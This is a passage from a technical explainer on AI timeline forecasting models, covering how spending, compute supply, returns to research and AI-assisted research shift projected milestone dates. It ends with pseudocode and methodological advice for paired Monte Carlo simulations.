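At *GATE*'s default settings, a planner who spends enough in one year to buy as many chips as already exist, at normal prices, gets only 37% of that number. How steeply the cost rises is an assumption. The two-year time scale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

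*GATE*'s cost formula also implies an ε of about 0.5 if each year the stock grows 2.6-fold and 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete, because a 1% rise in spending then buys about 0.35% more new chips at first. But the cost depends on how fast the stock grows, not on its size, so a lasting rise in spending eventually buys chips in full proportion. A lasting 5% rise leaves the stock 1.8% larger after one year and 3.6% larger after three, compared with 3.6% and 4.9% without the cost of expanding quickly.

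A one-year surge in spending is therefore an inefficient way to get compute, because it ends before supply can catch up.

Researchers are also hard to hire quickly. *GATE* assumes that 1% more research spending adds only about 0.35% more research labour, presumably because much of the money goes to higher salaries. If research labour responds less to spending than compute does, a lead fades faster than the formula predicts.

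Even when total chip supply is fixed, a leading laboratory with new funding can outbid others and increase its own compute. For a milestone that depends on the largest training run, that laboratory's supply matters more than world supply. But other buyers then get fewer chips, which delays the milestone if one of them is a laboratory whose published research the leader would have used.

### Construction times

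Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a laboratory must wait for compute at different scales of investment.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | None |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
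| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

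Epoch AI also doubted that investors would commit such sums in advance. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expected investors to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each increase. If so, η is positive but investment responds slowly, because investors have to wait for a data centre to open and a product to sell before they can judge the returns.

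The estimates are rough, and some projects have gone much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first phase of its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money. But very large projects can take longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, would take four to five years.

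Spending has not slowed, although Epoch AI expected it to. Capital spending at five large technology companies rose 118%, or about 2.2-fold, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices, so chip deliveries may not have grown as fast.

Electricity can limit compute even when chips are plentiful. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and *GATE* omits electricity supply from its expansion costs. A shortage of memory chips would also limit compute, since AI processors can't run without memory. Either shortage would reduce ε, and spending more on processors alone wouldn't fix it.

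If a shortage limits compute to the same amount in both runs of a simulation, extra spending doesn't change the path of compute, and the arrival date barely shifts. If longer project times only slow the growth of compute, a one-time increase that still happens shifts the date by more than it would under faster growth.

A long wait also delays the investors' response. The delay doesn't change the critical value of η, because a constant lead attracts the same extra money whether investors react to today's lead or the one from two years ago. But it does matter for milestones that arrive soon. If extra chips take two years to arrive, software follows the fixed-spending path until then, and a 3.1% lead falls to about 0.5%.

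### Estimating η from past spending

A first estimate of η is the continuous growth rate of a spending series divided by that of effective compute. In the data that Crox used, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 2.37.

| Series | Growth per year | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capital spending since GPT-4's release | 1.7-fold | 0.22 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2-fold | 0.33 |
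| Nvidia's revenue from AI processors, 2022 to 2024 | 3.0-fold | 0.46 |

These values lie on both sides of the critical value for some of METR's parameter settings, so they can't show whether leads fade or grow. The first series includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI, which makes its value too low. The third covers the surge of 2023, so its value is probably too high for normal years.

A bigger problem is that none of these ratios measures investors' response to capability, because spending raises effective compute even when investors ignore capability. Suppose investors don't respond to capability (η = 0), and spending rises 1% because interest rates fall. With λ = β = 1, effective compute eventually rises 2%. Dividing 1% by 2% gives 0.5, exactly the critical value.

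Other causes raise spending and effective compute together. Nvidia's H100 increased the computing power each dollar could buy, which improved AI and gave companies a reason to buy more chips. Investors also act on what they expect AI to do, so spending can rise before capability does. A chip shortage can have the opposite effect by holding down revenue when demand is strongest, because companies need chips to serve their customers.

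The investment response doesn't look smooth either. Effective compute grew quickly from 2020 to 2022 without an investment boom like the one that followed ChatGPT. When ChatGPT came out, what investors noticed changed much more than the underlying technology did. A single η would be too high for 2020 to 2022 and too low for the period after ChatGPT, so Davidson's wake-up may describe those years better, even though his growth rates were wrong.

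Revenue is somewhat better evidence, because it measures what customers will pay for. By the third quarter of 2026, AI revenue had grown at least as fast as investment. That could be because better AI earns more and companies reinvest the money, or because investors correctly predicted the growth.

The growth rates suggest a rough upper limit on η. In the earlier example, dollars double each year, cheaper chips raise compute growth to 2.6-fold, and λ = β = 1. If capability caused all of the growth in dollars, η would be 0.69 ÷ 1.91, or 0.36. A higher η is possible, but only if something else, such as a chip shortage or growing doubts about returns, was holding spending back at the same time.

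At that value, a software lead halves every 20 months instead of every 9. The 5% one-year pulse still shifts a milestone five years after its end by only about a day. A lasting 5% step from outside shifts a milestone five years away by about two months, compared with 19 days when spending is fixed. Investors' response matters much more for a step than for a pulse, and an error in η of 0.1 or 0.2 could change the step's effect by weeks.

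A sharper estimate would need cases in which capability changed unexpectedly and nothing else did. If one laboratory unexpectedly found a much better algorithm, researchers could compare its funding over the next two years with that of similar laboratories. Even then, some of its extra funding would be diverted from rivals, so the comparison would overstate how much total spending responds.

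## How returns to research change the shift

When every input rises by the same lasting percentage, λ and β don't affect the date shift. They do affect it when the rise is temporary, when only one input rises, or when AI does part of the research.

After a pulse, training compute returns to its old path and only software is ahead. Dividing the software lead by the growth rate of effective compute gives

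date shift ≈ λ/(λ + β) × s × (1 − e^(−λgD)) × e^(−λgt) ÷ g

Here s is the size of the pulse, D its length in years, and t the time from its end to the milestone. The fraction λ/(λ + β) is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from software. It ranges only from 0.44 to 0.77 across METR's ranges, so β has little effect on the answer. λ matters more for a distant milestone, because it also sets how fast the lead fades. Five years after a pulse, the lead is 2.6 times as large with λ = 0.8 as with λ = 1, but in both cases it is a few hours at most.

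### A shock to one input

Shocks often change the mix of inputs. A hiring wave adds researchers but no chips, and a lab can enlarge its next training run by taking chips from experiments.

In the middle of the ranges in METR's model, the return to researchers (α) is 0.21, the return to experiment compute (ζ) is 0.69, and β is 0.65. Software initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so ln E grows by 2.56 a year. In this example, the number of researchers rises 5% permanently and nothing else changes.

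1. Research input rises by about 1%, because researchers carry less than a quarter of the weight.
2. Software pulls ahead until the extra difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra research. That happens at a lead of 1% ÷ 0.65, or 1.6%. Half of the gain arrives within about eight months.
3. Effective compute is then 1.6% ahead, which is worth 0.016 ÷ 2.56 years, or a little over two days.

A 5% rise in training compute alone is worth 0.0488 ÷ 2.56 years, or seven days, and all of it arrives at once.

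| Input that rises 5% for good | Date shift at mid-range values | Across METR's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 days | 1 to 8 days |
| Training compute | 7 days | 7 days |
| Experiment compute | 7 days | 4 to 20 days |
| All three | 17 days | 12 to 30 days |

The training row doesn't vary because that gain bypasses research. The all-inputs row is slightly below the step formula's 19 days because software in METR's model starts out growing faster than its inputs can sustain, and a given lead amounts to less time when progress is fast. That row's range is wide for the same reason, since the model keeps software growth at fivefold whatever the exponents are, although most combinations couldn't sustain that rate.

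Estimates of the split between researchers and compute also differ. Whitfill and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, which gives researchers 67% of the weight and puts λ/β at 0.95. With those values, 5% more researchers would bring the milestone forward by more than four days, while 5% more experiment compute would bring it forward by only two days. METR gives researchers between 12% and 35% of the weight.

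Cunningham and colleagues suggest using each input's share of the research budget as its weight. A laboratory that spends its money well will shift it between researchers and chips until another dollar buys the same progress from either, and at that point each input's weight equals its budget share. Few laboratories publish those shares, and there is almost no public data on how much they spend running AI as a research assistant.

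### Estimates of the returns

The returns to research, λ/β, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 used 1.25. Estimates published since then come from historical data on a particular field, ratios of growth rates, and judgement.

Epoch AI's study of computer vision provides the best historical evidence on returns to research. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusts that figure to describe a company where AI has fully automated research and compute stays fixed.

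| Adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer harvest easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

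They put the range at 0.4 to 3.6. Their final figure is close to their starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions offset each other. They acknowledge that most of these adjustments are guesses or rest on thin evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research input. Both roughly triple each year in their data, so the returns are about 1. This method is only valid when algorithms are improving at a steady rate, and the result depends heavily on the measure of progress. Their survey includes estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold a year, for everything that goes into a model. If research input triples each year in both cases, the returns range from 0.4 to 2.1.

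*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar ratio, with efficiency measured on a fixed set of tasks, and estimates it at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

| Estimate | Central value | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 1.25 | | All research spending |
| METR | 1.4 | 0.8–3.3 | Researchers and compute |
| METR, researchers only | 0.3 | 0.1–1.2 | Compute held fixed |
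| Ho and Whitfill | 0.95 | | Researchers and compute at OpenAI |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | | Researchers and compute |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Research effort, fixed tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | AI researchers, compute held fixed |

Most of the central values are close to 1, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because several of the estimates draw on the same Epoch AI data and they don't all measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is best compared with METR's 0.3, since both describe what happens when research labour grows and compute doesn't. Much of that fourfold gap comes from Davidson and Houlden's first two adjustments, which count a smarter AI researcher as several ordinary ones. Without those adjustments, their figure would be about 0.4.

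For a pulse in all inputs, raising the returns to research (λ/β) from 0.4 to 3.6 increases software's share of progress from 29% to 78%, so the shift changes less than threefold. If only the number of researchers rises, and the rise lasts, the shift is proportional to λ/β, so the same increase in returns makes it nine times as large.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

All of these calculations multiply powers of labour and compute together, so more of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether this holds in real laboratories by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs replace each other easily, but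 if it is below 1, a shortage of one holds back research however much there is of the other.

The estimates use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose proportionally more than the relative price fell, which gave a σ of 2.58. A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper, and σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

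The data can't show which version is right. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that each laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over ten years would distort both. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, far more than the assumed ratio implies.

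In the second version, if a laboratory gets 5% more compute for every use, its largest training run grows 5%, and so does the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment. The laboratory can't run more of these experiments than before, so software progress doesn't speed up. At METR's mid-range values, the shift from this extra compute would fall from 14 days to seven.

But for a small rise in researchers, σ hardly matters unless it is extremely low. The table shows how much research input rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

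| σ | 5% more labour | 100 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5% | 35-fold |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 8% |

This dispute matters little when simulating a hiring wave, but when simulating a period in which AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold, the result depends almost entirely on it.

### Simulations of less compute

No published study has used these models to simulate a one-time funding shock like the one that followed ChatGPT, but two have simulated the opposite, a loss of compute. Those two studies are the closest available check on how strongly compute affects AI arrival dates.

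Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so algorithms eventually improve λ/β times as fast as compute grows. Halving compute growth therefore also halves the growth of the time horizon, which delays month-long tasks by four years in their model.

They checked two of their simplifications. Adding human researchers, whose numbers keep growing when compute slows, made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. The second check drew on their data on Llama and Qwen models, which suggest that each extra unit of compute lengthens the time horizon by less than the one before. Including this pattern raised the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven. The model also assumes no speedup from AI doing the research, and such a speedup could shorten the delays.

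A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) to compare two companies, one that keeps all its compute and one that suddenly loses nine tenths of its compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs. Inputs stay constant in both cases. The company with a tenth of the compute took about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

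#### Why the model needed changing

The usual equation, E = C × S, doesn't represent such a cut well, because C is the computation used for training so far and a cut affects only future computation.

Dividing C by ten overstates the delay, because it instantly cuts the effective compute of the company's best AI tenfold, even though the company still has that AI and can keep training it. If the modeller instead leaves C at its current value and slows its growth, every new algorithm still multiplies all of C, as if it had improved training runs that finished years earlier. Progress then slows by about half or less, which understates the delay.

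The modified model adds up effective compute as the company spends it:

growth in E per year = F × S

F is the number of training FLOP the company performs each year. A better algorithm makes each future FLOP count for more but doesn't change the contribution of FLOP already performed.

The same problem affects positive shocks. Suppose a laboratory finds an algorithm that makes training 10% more efficient while effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. The usual equation raises E by 10% that day, which brings milestones forward by 14 days. In the modified version, E is 1.9% higher after a month, 4.7% after three months and 9.2% after a year, so a milestone due a month after the discovery comes less than three days early. For a milestone several years away, the two versions give nearly the same shift from a lasting change.

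After a pulse, the extra FLOP stay in the modified model's total, as they do in *GATE*, and the lead they leave fades quickly.

The modified model still treats training as one continuous run. Laboratories sometimes restart training from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and that takes far longer when compute is scarce. A real tenfold cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the simulation suggests.

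#### Deriving the slowdown

N is the factor by which progress slows. When the two companies have the same effective compute, E, the one with less compute has taken longer to get there and relied more on better algorithms, so it has q times as much software efficiency.

1. Its experiment compute is ten times smaller, which divides research input by 10^ζ. Its software is q times better, which makes further gains q^β times harder. Software therefore improves more slowly by a factor of N = 10^ζ × q^β.
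2. Effective compute grows at the rate F × S ÷ E. With a tenth of the F and q times the S, that rate is lower by a factor of 10/q.
3. When F is constant, the growth of E settles at the growth rate of S, so the two slowdowns must be equal. N = 10/q, and so q = 10/N.
4. Putting that into the first equation gives N = 10^ζ × (10/N)^β, or

N = 10^((ζ + β)/(1 + β))

If ideas get harder to find extremely fast (a very large β), software can't make up for the missing compute and progress slows the full tenfold. If β is close to zero, progress slows only by the loss of research input, a factor of 10^ζ.

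The formula omits the change in research labour, but it still mostly matches the simulations. At the model's central settings, the slowdown stays between 5.2 and 6 regardless of how capable AI is when the cut happens. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, when people still do more of the research, the median slowdown is about five.

METR's mid-range exponents give a slowdown of 6.5, and its full ranges give 4 to 9. That is close to the simulated result, even though the exponents differ. In the AI Futures Model, ten times more experiment compute raises research effort only about 2.5-fold, so ζ is about 0.4. A sixfold slowdown then requires a β of about 1.7, well above METR's range of 0.3 to 1. The two models differ in how much experiments matter and how fast ideas get harder to find, and these differences roughly cancel.

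#### From a cut to a shock

The sixfold slowdown looks much larger than the shifts from these shocks because it assumes that compute never grows again. If compute instead fell tenfold and then resumed growing 2.6-fold a year, the step formula, applied in reverse, gives a delay of ln(10) ÷ 0.9555, or 2.4 years, whatever the returns to research.

Freezing inputs also changes the effect of small shocks. If the same exponent holds for small changes, 5% more compute speeds up progress by almost 4%, which saves about two weeks for each year between one milestone and the next. A milestone four years away would arrive nearly two months early, whereas the step formula gives a shift of 19 days at any distance.

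The delay also depends on when growth stops. In another run of the AI Futures Model, halting compute growth at the start of 2027 moved the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039, while halting it at the start of 2029 moved it only to March 2031. Research slows over the years after growth stops, rather than immediately, because the laboratory keeps all its chips but has no new ones to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

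### When AI does part of the research

A lead in software fades because further progress gets harder. Once AI does some of the research, the lead also raises research input, which offsets part of that growing difficulty.

Suppose software is 1% ahead. Ideas are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of software by β percent. Better AI also adds research labour, which raises the growth rate by some other percentage. Call the second number divided by the first the loop strength. A lead then fades at the rate

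β × (growth rate of S) × (1 − loop strength)

A loop strength of zero gives the earlier result. At 0.5, leads last twice as long as at zero for a given growth rate of software. At 1 they never fade, and above 1 they grow, even with no new chips or researchers. The investment response has the same kind of threshold, but this loop runs inside the laboratory and requires no extra spending.

In METR's model the loop is weak. Software that is 1% better lets AI automate slightly more tasks, so the same researchers can concentrate on fewer. With mid-range parameters, the loop strength is about 0.04 today and 0.11 when AI can automate 99% of AI research. Even with every parameter at its most favourable, it is 0.78, still below 1. A 5% rise in compute shifts the arrival date by 14 days without the loop and by 15 or 16 days with it.

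#### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues attempted a direct estimate in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for a loop strength above 1 multiplies three numbers:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of ln S)

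With the returns to research set to 1, the loop sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The figure of about 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute.

The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model gave conflicting results on whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold and corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56.

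They call the calculation rough, and two of its inputs could change the conclusion. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The returns, however, could be higher than 1, a value based on algorithms improving threefold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold while research input triples, the returns are 2.1.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
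|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Even the lower row of that table treats a gain in engineers' productivity as a gain in all research effort. Research also depends heavily on compute, so the true effect is smaller. If labour has a weight of 23.5%, the middle of METR's range, the fourfold gain gives a loop strength of only 0.13 at returns of 1, which is much closer to METR's own model.

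With λ = β = 1 and software growing 2.6-fold a year, a software lead halves every 9 months without the loop, every 10 months at a loop strength of 0.13, and every 20 months at 0.56. A one-year 5% pulse leaves software 3.1% ahead. Five years later, that lead would still be worth about 17 hours at a loop strength of 0.56, compared with one hour without the loop.

The longer half-life depends on software growing at the same speed as before. With a constant loop, though, the extra research labour would speed up software growth, which would use up easy ideas sooner. If the loop strength stays constant and below 1, software eventually grows fast enough that leads fade in about the same number of months as they did without the loop. Leads last longest while the loop is still getting stronger.

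There is decent evidence that the feedback from AI progress to AI research is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Both companies are reporting on their own products, but the change is large.

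#### What happens near full automation

A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the strength it would approach as AI takes over nearly all research tasks, with chips and human researchers fixed. The calculation separates two ways better AI adds to research: doing more kinds of tasks and doing each task with less compute.

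AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more of them. The slower kind of progress decides the outcome, and its returns to research have to exceed 1.

The central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likely limit, and its estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Progress sustained itself in 49% of all simulations, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency growth precisely would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

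This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' lower figure, because they measured what AI has added so far, when people still do much of the research. The later estimate also ignores any shortage of compute for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, and thinking can't replace experiments, a hundred times more AI labour would add very little and the loop would stay weak however well AI did its tasks.

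Davidson and Houlden reach a similar conclusion for a fully automated laboratory. At their median value for returns, 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. At returns of 0.8, each would take about 5% longer. They give a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first, and expect it to slow again as software nears its limits. A small difference in returns greatly changes how long a lead lasts, because it determines whether the lead shrinks or grows.

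The size of the shift also depends on the milestone. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is more likely to strengthen AI on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, than on the broader skills that matter for most jobs. If so, a shock could leave a lasting lead in algorithms and bring forward a milestone in AI research by weeks, while barely moving the date when AI can do most other work.

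## Running paired simulations and testing sensitivity

The hand formulas are no longer exact once AI speeds up its own research and inputs grow at different rates in different years. The short program below, which uses METR's model, can handle both.

### The procedure

The example dates the year in which AI can automate 99% of AI research.

1. Draw one set of parameters: α, ζ, β, v and f₀, the share of research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026.
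2. Calibrate the model on the inputs without the shock. This gives E_half, the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and a constant k that makes software start at fivefold growth a year.
3. Run the baseline and store software efficiency and effective compute at every step.
4. Run the model again with the same parameters, k and E_half, but with the shocked inputs.
5. In each run, find the first moment at which effective compute reaches the milestone, and interpolate between time steps.
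6. Subtract the date with the shock from the date without it, and store the difference.
7. Repeat with a new draw.

In pseudocode, with compute and staff both equal to 1 in January 2026:

```
simulate(s, S_base):
    S = 1
    for t from 2026 to 2110 in steps of dt:
        boost = (1 + s[t])^(1/(1-η)) * (S/S_base[t])^(η/(1-η))
        C = C_plan[t] * boost
        L = L_plan[t] * boost
        f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/(C*S))^v)
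        store t, S, ln(C*S)
        S = S * exp(dt * k * (L/(1-f))^α * C^ζ * S^(-β))

for i from 1 to 10000:
    draw α, ζ, β, v, f0
    E_half = ((1-f0)/f0)^(1/v)
    k = ln(5) * (1-f0)^α
    base  = simulate(no shock, boost fixed at 1)
    shock = simulate(s, base.S)
    target = ln(E_half) + ln(99)/v
    shift[i] = crossing(base, target) - crossing(shock, target)
```

The `boost` line is an addition to METR's model, which has no investment response. It raises inputs by the outside shock s and then by whatever investors add in response to better software. If η is zero, `boost` equals 1 + s. The shocked run uses the stored baseline, so the baseline has to run first.

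Suppose a draw has f₀ = 1/3 and v = 0.4. E_half is then 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times the effective compute of January 2026. The 99% milestone is at 99^2.5 times E_half, or about 550,000 times the January 2026 level.

Interpolation is simple because ln E is nearly linear over a short step. Suppose the target is 9.210, and in the baseline ln E is 9.100 on 1 January and 9.313 on 1 February. The baseline crosses the target 52% of the way through the month. If ln E in the shocked run is 0.030 higher throughout the month, that run crosses 38% of the way through, a shift of about 4 days. A program that only checks whether each month's value is above the target records 1 February for both runs, giving a shift of zero.

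Step 5 uses the first crossing because a run can cross the milestone more than once. When a 5% pulse in compute ends, effective compute falls 5% at once and takes about a week to recover, so a run that has crossed the milestone can drop below it and cross again. A program that searches backwards from the end of such a run finds the last crossing instead of the first.

### Combining the draws

The usual summary is the median of the differences. Subtracting one median date from the other looks equivalent but isn't, as three invented draws show:

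| Draw | Arrival without the shock | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 60 days |
| B | 2032 | 5 days |
| C | 2036 | 30 days |

The shock moves the median arrival date, which is in 2032, five days earlier, but the median shift across paired draws is 30 days. Subtracting medians gives only the shift in draws where AI arrives near the median date. Means don't have this problem, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. But a few draws with enormous shifts can dominate a mean, and the mean doesn't exist if AI never arrives in some draws.

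The Full Takeoff Model's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100, so about one draw in nine does not reach it by then. Leaving those draws out makes the forecast too early, because the median of all the draws is the 56th percentile of the draws that reach full automation.

For the shift, it helps to sort the pairs by what happened:

- If both runs arrive, store the difference.
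- If neither arrives, the shift is unknown, and recording a zero is a mistake for a lasting step. When inputs grow only 1.25-fold a year, as they do late in METR's path, a 5% step moves a date by 80 days, even if the date lies beyond the end of the simulation. For a pulse that ended decades earlier, zero is close enough.
- If only the shocked run arrives, the baseline has probably just missed the end date. Running the simulation for ten more years than the results need usually settles it.

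In some models, automation levels off below the milestone, so running the simulation longer won't produce an arrival. The analyst can then report the probability of arrival with and without the shock, and the median shift in arrival date among pairs where both runs reach the milestone.

Draws can also put AGI's arrival too early. In 1% of the Full Takeoff Model's samples, AGI arrived by early 2025, which didn't happen. A shock in 2026 can't change the arrival date in those draws, so keeping them adds zeros to the list of shifts.

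### Errors that hide the shift

**Time steps can be too long.** With monthly steps and no interpolation, every shift comes out as a whole number of months. A true shift of 19 days shows up as a month in 62% of draws and as zero in the rest, so the median is a month. A true shift of 12 days has a median of zero. The average is right in both cases, so the error can be hard to notice.

Interpolation removes most of this error. In METR's model, the growth rate of ln E can change by 0.2 a year within a year, so a straight line between monthly points can misplace the crossing by up to 40 minutes. That is harmless for a step but not for a pulse, whose effect after five years may be an hour. A daily grid fixes this and also captures the start and end of the shock more accurately, since a monthly grid turns a pulse of three and a half months into one of three or four.

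Using the same parameter draw in the baseline and shocked runs cancels the spread of arrival dates. Suppose those dates have a standard deviation of three years. If an analyst runs 10,000 baselines and 10,000 shocked runs with separately drawn parameters, the difference between the average dates has a random error of 3 years × √(2 ÷ 10,000), or 15 days, about as large as the effect of a 5% step. Reducing that error to one day would take 2.4 million runs on each side. If the runs are instead paired by draw, and the shifts vary by 10 days between draws, 10,000 pairs give the average shift to within about two and a half hours.

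Paired runs can get different parameters even when they share a random seed. If the shocked program draws one extra number first, such as the size of the shock, every parameter drawn after it changes. Drawing all the parameters in advance and saving them in a table avoids this.

**Recalibrating the shocked run.** In METR's model, a 5% step in all inputs that starts in January 2026 shifts the arrival date by about 17 days at mid-range values. If the program recalculates E_half from the shocked compute, the shift falls to about 10 days. If it also recalculates k so that software again starts at fivefold growth, both runs follow the same path in software and automation, and the shift is zero for a step of any size.

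The AI Futures Model has a similar weakness when its threshold comes from time horizons. An analyst who changes past compute and refits the trend may also move the threshold, so the shocked run should use the baseline threshold.

Whitfill and colleagues compare two paths for OpenAI's compute, one starting from the fitted trend line and the other from the latest data point. Because these starting levels differ, the paths differ from 2025 to 2027 for reasons unrelated to the slowdown. This doesn't matter in their model, because the forecast uses only growth rates. In METR's model, the gap would act as an extra step change on top of the intended shock.

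METR also stops its runs at 99.9999% automation to keep the numbers stable. The model divides human labour by the share of tasks left to people, which is one in a million at that point. A 99% milestone comes well before this cut-off, but a much more demanding one might not.

### Tests with known answers

An analyst can check the program on cases where the answer is known before trusting the results. A shock of zero must give a shift of exactly zero in every draw. If it doesn't, the two runs differ in something other than the shock.

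*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a second case, in which a laboratory that starts some months late can copy the research path of one that started on time and reach every milestone exactly that many months later. Compute quadruples each year in that scenario, so a laboratory that is a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. The matching test in METR's model is to move both the input series and the starting date 30 days earlier. Every milestone should then arrive 30 days earlier, whatever the parameters.

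The hand formulas also test the program. With α at zero, ζ and β at 1, and compute and software both growing 2.6-fold a year, the program should reproduce the 19-day shift in the arrival date from a lasting 5% step. For a one-year 5% pulse, it should give a shift of 6 days if arrival comes just after the pulse and about an hour if it comes five years later.

Whitfill and colleagues also offer a web tool that turns any path for compute into a path for METR's time horizon. It is a quick way to check lasting steps in compute, but it can't test pulses. In the tool, the horizon depends only on the current level of compute, so once compute returns to its old path, the horizon does too, and the shift is zero.

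### What moves the date

METR tested its model by fixing one parameter at a time, drawing the others as usual and recording the median year of 99% automation. Two parameters mattered most: the difficulty of finding new ideas (β) and the slowness of automation (1/v). Setting β to 0.9 gave a median of 2034. The median passed 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. The division of research between labour and compute had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model, compute by assumption and labour through automation.

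A commenter on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* tested harsher changes. Letting a shortage of compute or labour hold back research delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years, much less than the commenter had expected. Even with β set to a trillion, which stops software progress, the model reached 99% automation by 2045.

That is roughly what the equations imply. With f₀ at 37.5% and 1/v at 2.85, the milestone requires about two million times the effective compute of January 2026, and METR's assumed compute path alone reaches that level by about 2050. So the shape of the automation curve and the compute path account for much of the forecast. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

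In the AI Futures Model, the parameter with the largest known effect is the rate at which time-horizon doublings shorten or lengthen, which is the source of Kwa's range from 2028 to 2049. Its effect depends on other settings. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that assuming doublings of constant length moved his date five years later, to 2034. With constant doublings of about four months, as the recent trend suggested, the date was 2030. A test that changes one parameter at a time would miss this interaction.

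It would also miss changes to the equations. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project traced the five-year gap between its *AI 2027* model and its successor, for the date of a superhuman coder at Lifland's median settings:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI doing research | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
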